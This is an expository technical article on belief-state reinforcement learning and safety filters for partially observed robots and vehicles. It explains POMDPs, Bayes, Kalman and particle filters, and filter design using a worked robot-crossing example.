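# Belief-state reinforcement learning and safety filters for partially observed systems

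## The hidden state, the belief and the safety filter

Belief-state reinforcement learning trains a controller for a system whose full state the controller cannot see. The controller keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states the system might be in, and learns which action to take for each belief. A *safety filter* is a separate component between the controller and the machinery. It either lets the controller's proposed action through or replaces that action so that a safety requirement holds. Robots and driverless cars often need both because parked vans hide pedestrians, sensors return errors, and no instrument measures what another driver intends to do.

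### A robot at a crossing

A robot has to get over a crossing that is equally likely to be clear or blocked at the start. At each step the robot can go, look or wait. Going ends the run, with a reward of 10 if the crossing is clear at that moment and −100 if it is blocked. Looking and waiting each give a reward of −1. During each step the robot spends looking or waiting, a clear crossing becomes blocked with probability 0.05, and a blocked one clears with probability 0.10. Looking gives a reading of the state after any such change, and the reading is right 85% of the time. Waiting gives no reading.

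If the robot could see the crossing perfectly, it would face a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Under the Markov property, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, can use the current state alone. Here the best policy is to go when the crossing is clear and wait otherwise.

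A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps all of this, except that the controller cannot observe the state directly. It receives observations instead, and an observation model gives the probability of each one. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) write the POMDP as an eight-part tuple, (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, b₀), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*.

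| Part | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| S | states | clear, blocked |
| A | actions | go, look, wait |
| O | observations | "clear", "blocked", no reading |
| T(s′ \| s, a) | transition model | clear to blocked 0.05; blocked to clear 0.10 |
| Z(o \| s′, a) | observation model | a look is right with probability 0.85 |
| R(s, a) | reward | go: +10 or −100; look or wait: −1 |
| γ | discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later | 1, so later rewards count in full |
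| b₀ | initial belief | 0.5 clear, 0.5 blocked |

The tuple has no separate category for actions that gather information. Looking and waiting earn the same reward and affect the crossing in the same way, and differ only in the observation model.

### Why the latest reading is not enough

The simplest policy would use only the latest reading, going on "clear" and looking again otherwise. It fails because it ignores earlier readings. Let p be the probability that the crossing is clear. Going is then worth 10p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the robot looks twice and both readings are "clear", p is 0.97 by Bayes' rule and going is worth about 6 on average. If it reads "blocked" and then "clear", the latest reading is the same, but p is only 0.64 and going loses about 30 on average.

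History can matter even when every reading is identical. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a wall at either end stops the robot. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three squares that look alike. It moves east twice and doesn't see the goal either time. The probability that it is in the last square rises from 0.33 to 0.45 and then to 0.74, although its view hasn't changed. In general, any observation, however old, may contain information needed for the next decision.

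A controller needs to store more than its best guess of the state. After a single "clear" reading, p is 0.86, so the most likely state is clear. The right action at a clear crossing is to go, but going at p = 0.86 loses about 5 on average. The controller should look again at 0.86 and go at 0.97, but it can't distinguish the two if it stores only the most likely state.

### The belief as the state

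The full distribution over the present state replaces the history without loss. By the Markov property, the future depends on the past only through the present state. Two histories that lead to the same distribution over that state therefore have the same distribution of future outcomes under any plan, and a policy gains nothing by distinguishing them. The old belief, the action and the new reading are enough to compute the new belief, so the history doesn't need to be stored for updates either. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

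All of this depends on the model being right. If the sensor were correct only 60% of the time but the observation model set its accuracy at 85%, the readings would flip between "clear" and "blocked" more often than the model predicts. An engineer with the full log would soon notice. But the belief at the crossing is a single number that doesn't record the flipping, so the robot would keep giving each reading too much weight.

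Treating the belief as the state turns the POMDP into a fully observed problem, the *belief MDP*. The actions stay the same. The reward for an action is its average over the belief, ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s)R(s, a). For going, this is the formula above, which gives −45 at the start, when p is 0.5. The transitions run from belief to belief, with one successor for each possible reading. A first look leads to p = 0.86 with probability 0.52 and to p = 0.16 with probability 0.48. Kaelbling and her co-authors concede that this reward looks odd, since the controller seems to earn it merely for believing that it is in a good state. They reply that under a correct model the belief gives the true probabilities, so the average is the reward the controller can expect. An optimal policy for the belief MDP is then optimal for the POMDP too. However, the two physical states have become a continuum of beliefs, and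 an exact solution is infeasible for most problems of practical interest.

The idea is about sixty years old. In *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), Åström set out the control problem for a process with finitely many states. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), Smallwood and Sondik used machine maintenance as their example, where an operator sees outputs that are only probabilistically related to the machine's condition. They proved that with finitely many steps left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities, and they used that shape to compute optimal policies. By 1982, when Monahan published *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the applications included quality control and internal auditing. Kaelbling, Littman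 and Cassandra brought the work from operations research into artificial intelligence and split the controller into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy, which acts on it.

Reinforcement learning is one way to obtain that policy. The learner acts, usually in a simulator, collects rewards, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In the belief-state version, the policy takes the belief as its input.

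Most reinforcement-learning research trains a neural network with memory to form its own summary of the past instead of computing an explicit belief. Robotics and aerospace engineers routinely compute beliefs, and Gupta and colleagues give reasons to keep doing so. Engineers can replace a sensor or an estimator without changing the policy, and after a failure investigators can check whether the belief or the decision was wrong. A designer can also use the belief to calculate the probability of a dangerous state and set a limit on it, which the safety filter enforces.

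### The three parts of a safety filter

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reduce a large family of methods to three parts. A *monitor* checks the proposed action. A *fallback policy* supplies an action meant to keep the system safe, whatever the task requires. An *intervention rule* determines what the system executes when the proposed action fails the check. At the crossing, the monitor could compute the probability that the way is blocked, the fallback could be to wait, and the rule could be to wait whenever that probability is too high.

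The monitor passes a proposed action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. This test is stricter than a check for immediate harm, because a drone flying towards a wall is already unsafe once it can no longer brake in time. The only requirement on the intervention rule is that the executed action must pass the test whenever the fallback action does. Safety then carries over from one step to the next because each executed action leaves the fallback able to take over, even if it never runs.

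Safety filters differ most in how they intervene. The simplest rule is to switch to the fallback. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, point out that switching interferes least in principle but can make a machine jerk back and forth when the policy keeps pushing towards the limit. They describe an alternative that solves a small optimisation problem at every cycle to find the safe action closest to the proposed one. A third option is to mix the policy's command with the fallback's. The filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tracks how much room would remain if the vehicle braked now. When that room falls below a threshold, the filter blends braking into the policy's command at a fixed ratio.

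Because the safety argument rests on the filter, engineers can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this fails when the filter relies on a statistical test. Suppose the test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe action, and the policy may try again after each refusal. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. The paper instead has the filter certify a whole set of allowed actions at once and bounds the probability that the set contains any unsafe action.

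In one turn of the complete loop, the robot looks once, reads "clear", and updates p, the probability that the crossing is clear, from 0.50 to 0.86. The policy, a poor one, proposes going. Suppose the filter rejects going whenever the probability that the crossing is blocked is above 0.05. That probability is 0.14, so the filter substitutes waiting. The robot waits, and p falls to 0.83 because the crossing may have changed during that step and the robot has no new reading. The update has to use the executed action, because an estimator given the proposed one would place the robot on the far side of the road.

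*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a full system in which the controller and the filter both use the belief, and the filter corrects the controller's output.

### One belief, conflicting answers

Most safety filter theory assumes that the controller knows the state, so the filter only has to determine whether that state is safe. With a perfect view of the crossing, this is trivial. The filter blocks the "go" action when the crossing is blocked and allows it when the crossing is clear. At p = 0.86, the crossing could be in either state, so the filter must allow or refuse the action without knowing which decision is correct.

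The filter could require each action to be safe in every state that remains possible. Hsu and colleagues describe a case where this works well, in which a robot explores an unmapped building. The filter treats all unseen space as occupied and rejects any action after which the robot could not stop inside the space already known to be free. The guarantee holds because the building is static and the robot never mistakes an obstacle for free space. Neither condition holds at the crossing. Its state changes, and looks are wrong 15% of the time, so no run of "clear" readings brings the probability of a blocked crossing to zero. A filter that tolerates no risk would therefore never let the robot cross.

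Any filter that tolerates some risk must trade allowing unsafe actions against withholding useful ones. Wan and colleagues consider two states that require different safe decisions. Let α bound the probability that the filter allows an unsafe action, and let β be the probability that it withholds a useful one. Let δ measure how well the available information separates the two states, from 0 (identical distributions of readings) to 1 (no overlap). Then α + β + δ ≥ 1.

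For a single look δ is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.30. If the robot may go after one "clear" reading, each error is 0.15. If it needs two "clear" readings, and assuming the crossing doesn't change between them, the dangerous error falls to 0.0225 but the obstructive error rises to 0.2775, so the sum is still 0.30. Under the same assumption, a majority vote over three looks lowers the sum to about 0.12. Reducing the sum takes more information, because moving the threshold only trades one error for the other.

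A safety filter that ignores uncertainty can make a system both less safe and less useful. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) tests this in a simulated encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian whose destination is hidden. With a filter that used only the physical state, 77.7% of runs were safe, and the vehicle completed its task in only 37.6%. The test was harder than an ordinary street encounter because the pedestrian was an adversary that learned to move in ways that kept the vehicle's belief about the destination close to uniform.

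## Updating the belief exactly with Bayes' rule

After each step, the controller must update its belief using the executed action and the new reading. If the transition and observation models are correct, Bayes' rule gives the one correct new belief. Engineers call this procedure a *Bayes filter*, which is unrelated to a safety filter.

### Predict, multiply, normalise

Let b be the old belief, a the executed action and o the reading. For each state s′ the system might now be in, Bayes' rule gives

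b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) × Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

In the textbook chapter *Beliefs* (2022), Kochenderfer and colleagues simplify the top line using two assumptions built into every POMDP. The reading depends only on the new state and the action, so the first factor is the observation model, Z(o | s′, a). The new state depends only on the old state and the action, so the second factor is a sum over all possible previous states. The update then has three steps.

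1. **Predict** with the transition model: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).
2. **Multiply** by the likelihood of the reading: Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′).
3. **Normalise**, dividing each product by the sum of all of them so that the new belief adds up to 1.

The sum in step 3 is Pr(o | a, b), the probability that the model gave to this reading before it arrived. For a continuous state, b, T and (if readings are continuous) Z become densities, and an integral replaces the sum in the prediction:

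b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) ∫ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ds

With n states, the prediction takes at most n² multiplications, which a computer can do easily for a thousand states. The integral is harder because it usually has no closed-form solution. When it has none, engineers often use a particle filter, which approximates the belief with sampled states.

A robot can learn about its position from not seeing the goal. In the four-square example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the predicted probability of being in the goal square after the first move east is one third. The robot then doesn't see the goal. This observation has likelihood 0 in the goal square and 1 in every other square, so step 2 sets the goal square's probability to 0 and step 3 multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1.5. The probability of the last square rises from 0.30 to 0.45.

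### Three looks at the crossing

Let q = 1 − p be the probability that the crossing is blocked. A blocked crossing stays blocked with probability 0.90, and an unblocked one becomes blocked with probability 0.05, so the predicted probability that the crossing is blocked at the next step is 0.90q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.85q.

The robot starts at q = 0.5 and looks. The prediction is 0.475. A "clear" reading has likelihood 0.15 if the crossing is blocked and 0.85 if it is clear, so the two products are 0.475 × 0.15 = 0.071 and 0.525 × 0.85 = 0.446. They add up to 0.5175, and 0.071 is 13.8% of that. Further "clear" readings continue the sequence:

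| Look | Blocked, before the reading | Chance of reading "clear" | Blocked, after reading "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 51.8% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 73.3% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 79.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 80.6% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 80.8% | 1.1% |

The last column stops falling at about 1.1% because the crossing can change between looks. If it could not change, each "clear" reading would multiply the odds of a blockage by 0.15/0.85, and enough of them would bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. At that 1.1% level, each prediction raises q to 5.9% and each "clear" reading brings it back to 1.1%. Setting the new q equal to the old one gives 0.595q² − 0.6875q + 0.0075 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is 0.0110.

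More looks with the same sensor cannot reduce the risk below 1.1%, so a stricter risk limit would rule out crossing altogether. A sensor that was right 95% of the time would lower this minimum to 0.3%.

When the robot waits, it applies only the prediction step. If it waits indefinitely, q approaches 1/3 whatever its initial value, because 0.05 + 0.85 × 1/3 = 1/3.

### Missing, late and simultaneous readings

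Real sensors don't always deliver one reading per step. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) deals with messages between robots that arrive late or not at all. When a message is missing, the estimator predicts without correcting. When a message arrives late, the estimator uses it to correct the estimate for the time it was sent, then predicts forward to the present. When several arrive together, it processes them in the order they were sent.

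Timing matters even at the crossing. Suppose the first look reads "clear" but the reading arrives one step late. Applying the reading to the step when it was taken puts the danger at 13.8%, and predicting one step forward raises that to 16.7%. If the estimator treats the reading as current, it gets 12.8%, which is too low.

When two sensors read at the same moment, the filter predicts once and then multiplies by the likelihood of each reading. If two cameras both read "clear" in the first step, q falls to 2.7%, compared with 3.4% for two looks in succession. Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the cameras' errors are independent given the state, and two cameras facing the same glare can easily make the same mistake.

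### The Kalman filter

The *Kalman filter* is the best-known case in which the integral has a closed form. The next state must be a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, the reading must be a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, and the starting belief must be Gaussian. Every later belief is then Gaussian, so the estimator only has to store its mean and variance.

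For example, a vehicle's position on a straight track might have mean 5.5 metres and variance 0.75. The vehicle drives 2 metres, and wheel slip adds 0.25 to the variance, so the predicted position has mean 7.5 and variance 1. A position sensor with error variance 0.25 then takes a reading. The *gain* is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the predicted and sensor variances, 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The mean moves that fraction of the way from the prediction to the reading, and the variance falls to (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2. A reading of 7.6 moves the mean to 7.58, and a reading of 9.4 moves it to 9.02. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) describes this update as a weighted average in which each estimate's weight is inversely proportional to its variance. Here the sensor reading gets four times the weight of the prediction.

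With several dimensions, the variance becomes a covariance matrix P. Write x for the mean, u for the control input, z for the reading, F and B for the matrices that describe the motion, H for the matrix that maps states to readings, and Q and R for the covariances of the motion noise and sensor noise. The same steps are then:

- Predict: x̄ = Fx + Bu and P̄ = FPFᵀ + Q
- Gain: K = P̄Hᵀ(HP̄Hᵀ + R)⁻¹
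- Correct: x′ = x̄ + K(z − Hx̄) and P′ = (I − KH)P̄

Chiani, Petris and Win (2026) derive these equations in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* without assuming that anything is Gaussian. They treat the prediction as a second sensor reading, stack it with the real one, and solve for the state by weighted least squares. The result is the best linear unbiased estimate for any noise with the stated covariances, but x′ and P′ describe the whole belief only in the Gaussian case.

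The difference matters to a safety filter. Suppose the vehicle must not be past 8.5 metres, and the belief about its position has mean 7.58 and variance 0.2. If the belief is Gaussian, the probability that the vehicle is past this limit is 2%. If the designer knows only the mean and variance, the probability could be as high as 19%.

The variance formula doesn't contain the reading, so the variance is the same after a surprising reading as after an expected one. A faulty reading of 75 metres would move the mean to 61.5, but the variance would still be 0.2. At the crossing, however, a surprising reading raises the uncertainty. One "blocked" reading at the floor takes q from 1.1% to 26%.

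If the vehicle keeps driving and taking readings with the same noise, the Kalman filter's variance after each reading also levels off, going from 0.200 to 0.161 to 0.155 and staying there, because by then each move adds as much uncertainty as the next reading removes.

### Continuous motion between measurements

A vehicle doesn't move in steps. It moves all the time, and its sensors report at intervals. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* handles this with a *continuous-discrete* update, in which prediction runs continuously and correction happens only when a measurement arrives. In one dimension, with velocity v and noise strength σ, the belief density between measurements follows the Fokker–Planck equation:

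∂b/∂t = −∂(vb)/∂x + ½ ∂²(σ²b)/∂x²

The first term carries the density along with the motion, and the second spreads it out. When a measurement arrives, the estimator multiplies the density by the likelihood and normalises it as before, which makes the density jump.

Suppose the vehicle on the track moves at 2 metres per second, σ² is 0.25, and there is one reading per second. Once the variance settles into a repeating cycle, it rises steadily from 0.155 to 0.405 between readings and drops back to 0.155 at each reading. For nonlinear systems, the spreading and the jump generally have no closed form, so the paper uses particles instead.

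The paper's safety filter updates more often than the sensors because a vehicle can enter a dangerous area between two measurements. A filter that kept the belief from the last reading would use a variance of 0.155 when the correct value was as high as 0.405.

### Tracking only which states are possible

Sometimes engineers know what can happen but not how often. They can still track the belief support, the set of states with probability above zero. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, define the update as follows, where B is the old support:

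B′ = { s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and Z(o | s′) > 0 }

A state stays in the set if the system could have reached it and produced the reading there. The sizes of the probabilities don't matter. The earlier paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) used this simplified update to build shields from a model that lists only the possible transitions and observations.

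The support is a coarse approximation of the belief. At the crossing, it still contains both states after any number of looks, because every look can be wrong. In the four-square example, the support is the same three squares after each move, even as their probabilities change. The support is most useful when some readings rule states out completely. There are finitely many supports, whereas beliefs form a continuum. However, the number of supports grows quickly with the number of states, and 20 states have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets.

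Omitting a possible transition from the list is more serious than including one that never happens. An extra transition may add unnecessary states to the support, which makes the filter too cautious. If a transition is missing, the true state can drop out of the support, and the filter may then allow an action that is unsafe in that state.

### Readings that the model rules out

Suppose we model the crossing with a perfect sensor and assume that a blocked crossing never clears. The robot then reads "blocked" followed by "clear". The second reading has probability zero under this model, so both products in step 2 are zero. Step 3 then divides zero by zero, which gives no new belief. The second reading shows that the model is wrong, and Bayes' rule gives no way to continue with it.

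Software still has to return something after an impossible reading. The code in *Beliefs* returns a uniform distribution, which keeps the program running but can be dangerous if a safety filter relies on that belief. On a map of 1,000 cells, 10 of them hazardous, a uniform belief gives a 1% probability of being in a hazardous cell, so a filter with a 5% limit would let the robot carry on even though its model had just failed. The support update instead produces an empty set. A program that checks whether an action is safe in every state of an empty set finds no counterexample and approves any action. In both cases it is safer to treat the impossible reading as an alarm and switch to the fallback.

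One precaution is to give every reading a nonzero probability in every state. Mehta (2026), in *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models*, calls this the non-degeneracy condition and shows that it keeps the denominator above zero for every sequence of readings, though it doesn't make the model right. A Gaussian sensor model meets the equivalent condition automatically, so the Kalman filter accepted the reading of 75 metres without an error.

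### When a wrong starting belief fades

The update needs a starting belief, and the designer may have guessed it badly. Whether a bad guess still affects later beliefs depends on *filter stability*. A Bayes filter is stable if different starting beliefs lead to nearly the same belief after enough updates (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*).

The crossing has this property. If one robot starts at q = 50%, another starts at 99%, and both read "clear" every time, their beliefs are 14% and 59% after one look, 1.5% and 4.3% after three, and 1.1% and 1.2% after five. The beliefs converge partly because the crossing itself changes. Each prediction multiplies the gap between them by 0.85, so the gap would shrink even if neither robot ever looked.

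Readings usually narrow the gap too, but a single reading can widen it. If one robot is at 1.1% and the other at 5%, a "blocked" reading takes them to 26% and 37%. This makes general guarantees hard to obtain. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) shows that each step multiplies the expected gap by at most (1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(Z)), where δ(T) is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states, and δ(Z) is the same for the distributions of readings. When a robot looks at the crossing, the overlaps are 0.15 and 0.30, so the bound is 1.445. Because this is above 1, it doesn't guarantee that the gap shrinks. A lemma in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) does apply, because every transition at the crossing has a probability of at least 0.05. It bounds the gap after t steps by 38 × 0.947ᵗ times its starting size. This bound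 takes 68 steps to fall below the starting gap, while the two robots above needed about five to agree.

The argument is simpler for the Kalman filter. *Stochastic Analysis Seminar on Filtering Theory* (2014) outlines it in two steps, first showing that the variance settles, and therefore the gain does too, and then checking that the influence of the starting point dies away. Once the gain settles at 0.62 on the track, each update keeps only 38% of any error in the starting mean. An error of 10 metres shrinks to less than 10 centimetres after five readings.

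The error from a wrong prior can also last for ever, even in a system that is always changing. Mehta presents an example from Kaijser in which four states form a ring, and at each step the system either stays put or moves to the next state, with equal probability. A perfect sensor reports only whether the state's number is odd or even. Every move changes the reading, so the observer can count the moves exactly. But starting in state 1 produces the same readings as starting in state 3, so the observer can never tell which of them the system started in. If the true odds were 50:50 and the observer assumed 90:10, the observer's belief would always be 40 percentage points away from the correct one.

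Oddly, a slightly worse sensor cures this. If every reading has some chance of being wrong, the observer gradually loses count of the moves, the ring's own randomness takes over, and the prior fades. Mehta proves that any one of three conditions is enough for stability in a finite model:

- The system itself forgets where it started, and every reading is possible in every state.
- The model is *observable*, meaning that different starting beliefs always predict different patterns of readings.
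- The model is *detectable*, meaning that any differences the readings can't reveal die out by themselves, and again every reading is possible in every state.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) gives detectability as a necessary and sufficient condition for a finite filter to be stable. The condition needs the proviso about readings, because Kaijser's ring is detectable (its state probabilities converge from any start) but its filter is unstable.

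Even a stable filter may forget its prior too slowly to be useful. Dobson and colleagues construct a model in which the time needed to forget grows in proportion to the number of states, even though the sensor meets a fixed standard of informativeness. Kara and Yüksel point out that results for uncontrolled systems don't carry over directly to controlled ones, because a policy can make actions depend on past readings in any way. If a hidden quantity never changes and only one action measures it, the filter will keep its prior on that quantity indefinitely under a policy that avoids that action.

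An estimator also needs the right model to recover from a wrong initial belief. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) separates the problem of a wrong initial belief from that of a wrong model. An estimator with a wrong sensor model makes a new error at every reading, no matter how well the effects of earlier errors fade.

Kara and Yüksel's guarantees also require that the assumed prior doesn't exclude any state that the true prior allows. At the crossing, a robot that starts out certain that the road is clear recovers, because the first prediction puts 5% back on "blocked". If the crossing never changed, the probability of "blocked" would stay at zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. *Beliefs* recommends starting with a spread-out belief when there is little information, or waiting for an informative reading first. For example, a car that recognises a unique landmark and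 measures its distance from it can start with a ring of possible positions around the landmark.

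## Approximate beliefs: particles and learned memory

The exact update needs either a small set of states or equations with a closed-form solution, and many machines have neither. For example, a robot might have to track its heading and its two position coordinates on a floor plan. Dividing each of these three quantities into 100 cells gives a million states, and the prediction step then takes up to 10¹² multiplications. Adding a velocity for each quantity raises the number of states to 10¹². A continuous model avoids the cells, but the integral in its update rarely has a closed form. Engineers therefore approximate the belief, usually in one of four ways.

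| Approximation | What it stores | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | a mean and a covariance | very cheap | allows only one peak |
| Particle filter | sampled states with weights | fits any shape of belief and almost any model | may have no sample in a rare state |
| Learned memory | a vector inside a neural network | needs no hand-written model and accepts images | may drop what a safety check needs |
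| Set-membership filter | a region that contains the state | needs limits on the noise, not its probabilities | loses its guarantee if an error exceeds the limit |

### The extended Kalman filter

The extended Kalman filter replaces nonlinear motion and sensor equations with linear approximations at the current mean, then applies the ordinary Kalman equations. This works when the belief is narrow enough that the original equations are nearly linear across it.

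The extended Kalman filter can fail badly when the belief is wide. Suppose a vehicle on a straight track measures its distance from a beacon 3 metres to the side of the track's zero mark. The predicted position has mean 1 and variance 4, and the sensor's error variance is 0.01. A reading of 5 metres means that the vehicle is at about +4 or −4. The exact update gives these positions probabilities of about 88% and 12%. The filter instead gives a mean of 6.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so it assigns almost all the probability to positions where the vehicle cannot be.

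A better approximation of the curve would move the estimate to +4, but no single Gaussian can have a peak at both positions. Gupta and colleagues point out that a belief with one peak and a belief with two can have similar means and covariances but require entirely different actions.

### The particle filter: move, weight, resample

A particle filter stores many sampled states, called particles, and treats the weighted collection as the belief. Elfring, Torta and van de Molengraft (2021), in *Particle Filters*, attribute its popularity to two advantages. With enough particles it can represent a belief of any shape, and it places few restrictions on the models. The program only has to simulate the motion and calculate how likely a reading is in a given state. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, use the standard version, which has three steps:

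1. Move: for each particle, draw a next state from the transition model T(s′ | s, a), using the executed action.
2. Weight: multiply each particle's weight by the likelihood of the reading, Z(o | s′), and divide by the total.
3. Resample: draw the same number of particles from the collection, with replacement and with probabilities equal to the weights. Then make all the weights equal.

Suppose 100 particles represent the crossing, 50 in each state, and the robot looks. After the move, 47 might be blocked and 53 clear. A "clear" reading multiplies the blocked particles' weights by 0.15 and the clear ones' by 0.85, which leaves 13.5% of the total weight on "blocked", compared with the exact figure of 13.8%.

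Without the third step, almost all the weight soon ends up on one particle, a problem engineers call *weight degeneracy*. Elfring and colleagues simulated a robot that used 500 particles to locate itself among four landmarks. One particle held about half the weight after the first update, and one held practically all of it from the fifth time step on. A single particle can't represent uncertainty. Precise sensors make the problem worse because fewer particles fit each reading. In the beacon example, only about 18 of 500 particles drawn from the prediction would lie within 25 centimetres of either possible position.

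The usual measure of degeneracy is the *effective sample size*, 1/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of particle i. For N particles, it ranges from N, when all weights are equal, to 1, when one particle has all the weight. Many filters resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. In the tutorial's simulations, a threshold of N/4 cut the number of resampling steps by a factor of 3.9, while the choice of rule changed the average error by only a few percent.

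Resampling creates a different problem, because it copies heavy particles and deletes light ones. The copies separate at the next move only if the motion is noisy enough. In another of the tutorial's simulations it wasn't, and all 500 particles converged to what looked like a single dot. The problem is most severe for a quantity that never changes, such as the mass of a load, because each resampling can remove candidate values and no move brings them back. A common remedy, *roughening*, shifts each copy by a small random amount. According to *A Survey of Recent Advances in Particle Filters and Remaining Challenges*, it works well in practice but often makes the belief too spread out.

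### When no particle is in the hazard

After three "clear" readings at the crossing, the true probability of a blockage is 1.5%. If 100 particles are independent draws from that belief, the chance that none of them is blocked is 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 22%. A safety filter that counts particles would then estimate the risk as zero and let the robot proceed even if the risk limit were zero. With 1,000 particles, the chance that none is blocked falls to about 3 in 10 million.

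A count above zero can still give an inaccurate estimate. The estimate's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is now the true hazard probability. For p = 1.5%, this is 1.2 percentage points with 100 particles, 0.4 with 1,000 and 0.12 with 10,000. Under a 2% limit, a filter with 1,000 particles would wrongly refuse to let the robot proceed about 8% of the time.

Resampling causes most of the 22%. Just before the third reading, the probability of a blockage is 7.9%, so about 8 of the 100 particles are blocked, and the chance that none is blocked is about 0.03%. The reading lowers the weights of the blocked particles but doesn't delete them, so a safety filter should use the weighted particles before resampling. A high effective sample size doesn't rule out this loss. With 8 blocked and 92 clear particles, it is about 95 out of 100, but resampling would still delete all 8 blocked particles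 about 22% of the time.

At the crossing, the filter lacks blocked particles only briefly, because the next move turns about 5% of the clear particles into blocked ones. Rare faults are harder to track. Suppose a part fails with probability 1 in 10,000 per step, and the part is working in all 1,000 of the filter's particles. The filter then gains a particle with a failed part in only about 10% of steps. When the real part fails and the readings change, the filter may have no such particle to give more weight.

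Thrun, Langford and Verma, in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, address this by placing extra particles in high-risk states. They draw particles in proportion to each state's probability multiplied by a risk value, which reflects how bad it would be to lose track of that state. At the crossing, risk values of 20 for "blocked" and 1 for "clear" would assign about 23 of every 100 particles to a 1.5% hazard. The safety filter must then divide each particle's weight by its risk value, or it will estimate the hazard at 23%.

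The researchers tested the method with data from a robot in the dining room of an assisted-living home, where boundaries were meant to keep it from hurting people. After the robot lost its position completely, the average number of boundary violations was 57 with the new filter and 96 with an ordinary one. On simulated data from a rover with wheel faults, the new filter's error was nearly zero with 1,000 particles, while the ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000. The rover result depended on a loss function they had tuned by hand.

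### How the error falls with more particles

The square-root formula above assumes independent draws from the true belief, but a running filter draws from its own earlier approximation, so errors can carry over from step to step. Tan and Xu bound the resulting error in a policy's value by a multiple of J^(−1/(2κ)), where J is the number of particles and κ is a constant from the particle-filter analysis. Halving this bound takes four times as many particles if κ is 1, as in the square-root formula, and sixteen times as many if κ is 2. The proof also requires the next-state distributions from all states to overlap, which Tan and Xu call a stringent but rather unavoidable condition.

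*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) bounds the error in a planner's estimate of its worst costs. The bound depends on the number of particles and on how many steps ahead the planner simulates, since each simulated step adds error to the particle belief. The number of particles needed rises steeply with the number of hidden quantities, and a robot has to process every particle before its next action.

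### Memory inside a neural network

A particle filter still needs a transition model and an observation model. For a camera, the observation model would have to give the probability of every possible image in every state. A network that learns its own summary of the past avoids this.

A recurrent network computes a new memory from the old memory, the last action and the new observation. The exact update uses the same inputs, but with the belief in place of the memory. A transformer instead computes its summary from the stored sequence of past observations. A world model, which is a network that learns to predict what happens next, usually contains one of these two kinds of memory.

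*NashDreamer* (2026) describes the world model in DreamerV3, an existing reinforcement-learning system. The model's *latent state*, its internal summary of the past, combines a recurrent vector h with a random code z. Before each observation, the network predicts a distribution over z, called the prior, from h alone. After the observation, it computes a second distribution, called the posterior, from h and the observation. The training loss penalises errors in reconstructing the observation and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. It also penalises differences between the prior and the posterior.

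The prior and posterior correspond to the belief before and after a reading, and *World Models* (2026), a survey, treats the posterior as the agent's belief. However, the posterior gives probabilities for learned codes, not for "clear" and "blocked", so a safety filter needs another component to translate them. Planning also has to rely on the prior, because imagined futures include no observations. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) treats the difference between prior and posterior as critical in a driving model.

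A model that samples one code at a time can represent only one explanation of events. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) keeps several codes as particles. This consistently improved performance in a pursuit game where the predators switched strategies at random, and two particles were enough to cover the strategies that mattered.

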